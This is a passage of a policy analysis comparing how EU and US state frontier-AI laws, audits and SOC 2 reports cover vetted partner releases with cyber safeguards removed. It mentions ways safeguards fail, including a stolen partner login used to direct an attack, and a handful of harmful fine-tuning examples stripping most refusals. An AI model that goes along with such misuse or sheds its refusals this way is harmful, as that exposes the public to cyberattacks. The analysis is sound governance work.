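Neither law settles whether switching off a classifier creates a substantially modified version. Both leave the developer to explain in its framework how it decides. OpenAI could reasonably count GPT-6 Cyber as modified, since the model had further training, but treat Daybreak Blue as the same model with different settings. In that case, it wouldn't need a new report for Daybreak Blue.

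Even when a report is due, a large developer only has to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. If the framework doesn't require an attack on the partner version, the report can comply with the law without mentioning one. The report must also list "generally applicable" restrictions on use, which arguably don't include the exceptions for vetted customers. Developers can include all this in a system card.

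The definition of catastrophic risk leaves a larger gap for cyber partners. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. For a cyberattack to count, the model must also act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". So if a thief used a partner's login and directed Mythos through each stage of an attack, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it caused. It might be covered if the thief left the model to attack by itself.

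For biological weapons, the laws cover expert-level help from a model even when a human directs the work, so they are more likely to produce evidence about biology partners than about security partners. The EU's Code does not have this gap because its definition of cyber risk includes making attacks easier for malicious people.

New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This makes any promise in the framework to test partner access enforceable, but it also gives the developer a reason to leave that promise out.

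### What the Illinois auditor checks

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that would have introduced annual audits in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. New York also dropped an audit requirement that was in earlier drafts of its RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

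Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states with mandatory independent audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

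But the audit covers compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, not how well the safeguards work. If a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will attack every partner version for at least 100 hours, the auditor can ask for the testers' records and report a deviation if they spent only 20. If the developer promises only to "consider appropriate testing", the auditor may find that it complied even though no one attacked the partner version.

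The auditor could still uncover useful evidence. The audit report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, which might cover who can approve an exemption from the classifiers. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor could ask what evidence supports a public claim that partner access is safe.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The AI Office, by contrast, must receive the Model Report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

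A yearly audit will also lag behind the changes it covers. Anthropic replaced a classifier, changed its retention rule twice and loosened Fable's cyber restrictions between June and November 2026. An auditor who arrived in December could reconstruct those decisions from records but would be too late to affect them.

### Who is responsible after fine-tuning or resale?

When the insurer fine-tunes a model, it could in theory become responsible for the result as a developer. EU guidelines treat a customer as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

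Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this threshold. A common estimate of the computing operations needed for training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model trains on. Suppose the insurer trains a model with 200 billion weights on 5,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. *D* is then 15 million and *C* is about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. If the original model took 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or roughly 185,000 times as much as the insurer used.

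The computing power used for fine-tuning is a poor measure of its effect on safeguards, since in one case ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of a model's refusals. An attacker could do the same while staying well below the compute threshold. The original developer therefore remains the important party, and the Code's requirement of robustness against fine-tuning attacks applies to that developer.

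The California and New York laws have a similar result. A company is a frontier developer under them only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the insurer doesn't qualify. OpenAI is more likely to qualify because it runs the training on its own service, but it would have to produce a separate transparency report only if it considered the insurer's variant substantially modified. If the original model and the fine-tuning together took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as may be true of many older models on these services, neither law requires anything.

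Cloud providers have few duties when they resell someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. Amazon therefore doesn't take on a frontier developer's duties by offering GPT-5.6-Cyber on Bedrock, although it could have them for models it trains itself. OpenAI keeps its duties, but the law doesn't specifically require it to show that Amazon runs the same classifiers.

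The EU's Code goes slightly further by encouraging developers to cooperate with licensees. If the AI Office asks, developers must also be able to describe what they know about how their model fits into larger systems, so a developer that never checks the cloud copy of its model might have little to report.

### Why SOC 2 doesn't fill the gap

Enterprise customers often ask AI developers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls against set criteria. The security criteria are required, and the company can choose to add any of those for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months to a year.

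These reports can help show a customer, such as a bank or law firm, that its secrets are safe from outsiders and from the developer's staff. An auditor might check whether a sample of the developer's former employees lost access on time, or whether the system deletes prompts as promised under zero data retention.

Customers can misuse a model without breaking into the developer's systems. If a vetted partner logs in correctly and asks for ransomware, every control in the SOC 2 report may have worked. A favorable report could even confirm that the developer reliably deletes the records that would have revealed a slow attack.

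SOC 2 is more relevant to stolen logins because it covers how the developer manages access to its systems. But SOC 2 reports often list controls that customers must operate themselves, such as protecting API keys. The auditor doesn't check whether each partner protects its key.

A developer could also ask the accountants to examine its vetting. They might check 50 approved applications and find that reviewers completed every step on the checklist. This would show that the reviewers followed the procedure, but not that the procedure detects impostors.

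### One vetted release under all the rules

Suppose a developer that has signed the EU's Code launches a programme like Daybreak Blue in spring 2028, when all the rules above apply. Security companies in Europe and the United States get a frontier model that is already on sale, but without its cyber classifiers. The developer has measured the model's capabilities with safeguards off. It hasn't attacked the safeguards that remain for partners, and it hasn't committed to doing so in its framework.

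| Information | AI Office | Illinois auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A less guarded version exists | Yes, with differences in safeguards and risks | Yes, if relevant to compliance | Only if the developer reports it as a modified version or chooses to mention it |
| Capability results with safeguards off | All relevant results | Yes, if needed for the audit | A summary, perhaps only from the original launch |
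| Nobody attacked the remaining safeguards | Should be apparent from the report | Perhaps, but not a breach of the framework | Probably nothing |
| How many impostors pass the vetting | Nothing, unless the developer tests this | Nothing, unless the developer tests this | Nothing required |
| A thief uses a partner's login for a serious cyberattack | Initial report within five days of learning the model was involved | No specific notice | No specific notice |

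State officials might not hear about the cyberattack either. Illinois and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California within 15 days, but all three define those incidents mainly by injury, death or catastrophic harm. The theft of customer records from 40 companies might not meet any of these definitions.

The AI Office would therefore learn much more than anyone else. It could ask why the developer hadn't tested the remaining safeguards, while a customer choosing between two partner programmes might not know they were untested. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with EU disclosures, which go directly to regulators. For vetted access, the EU's approach would probably produce better evidence but keep most of it from the public.

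### Trade secrets and security

Developers can reasonably object that a detailed report on each tier would help thieves choose whose login to steal. It could also reveal customers' names or the design of a classifier that cost millions to develop.

All these rules allow for such concerns. Under the Code, developers must publish a summary only if, and only as far as, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The three state laws permit redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Illinois also lets developers bind auditors to confidentiality, restrict their notes and require them to read documents on site.

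The state laws limit this secrecy. A developer that redacts a required document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. These rules may not apply to a risk report published voluntarily, and they don't help if the developer was never required to cover partner access.

A more practical objection is that there are too many configurations to test separately. A developer with three models, four access tiers and three cloud routes has 36 combinations, and one team would need nearly three years to evaluate them all at 20 business days each. But the Code doesn't require developers to repeat assessments that remain valid. They could test the least guarded version of the most capable model thoroughly, then check that the other versions have the same safeguards or stronger ones. Fine-tuned variants and customers without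 stored records would still need their own tests.
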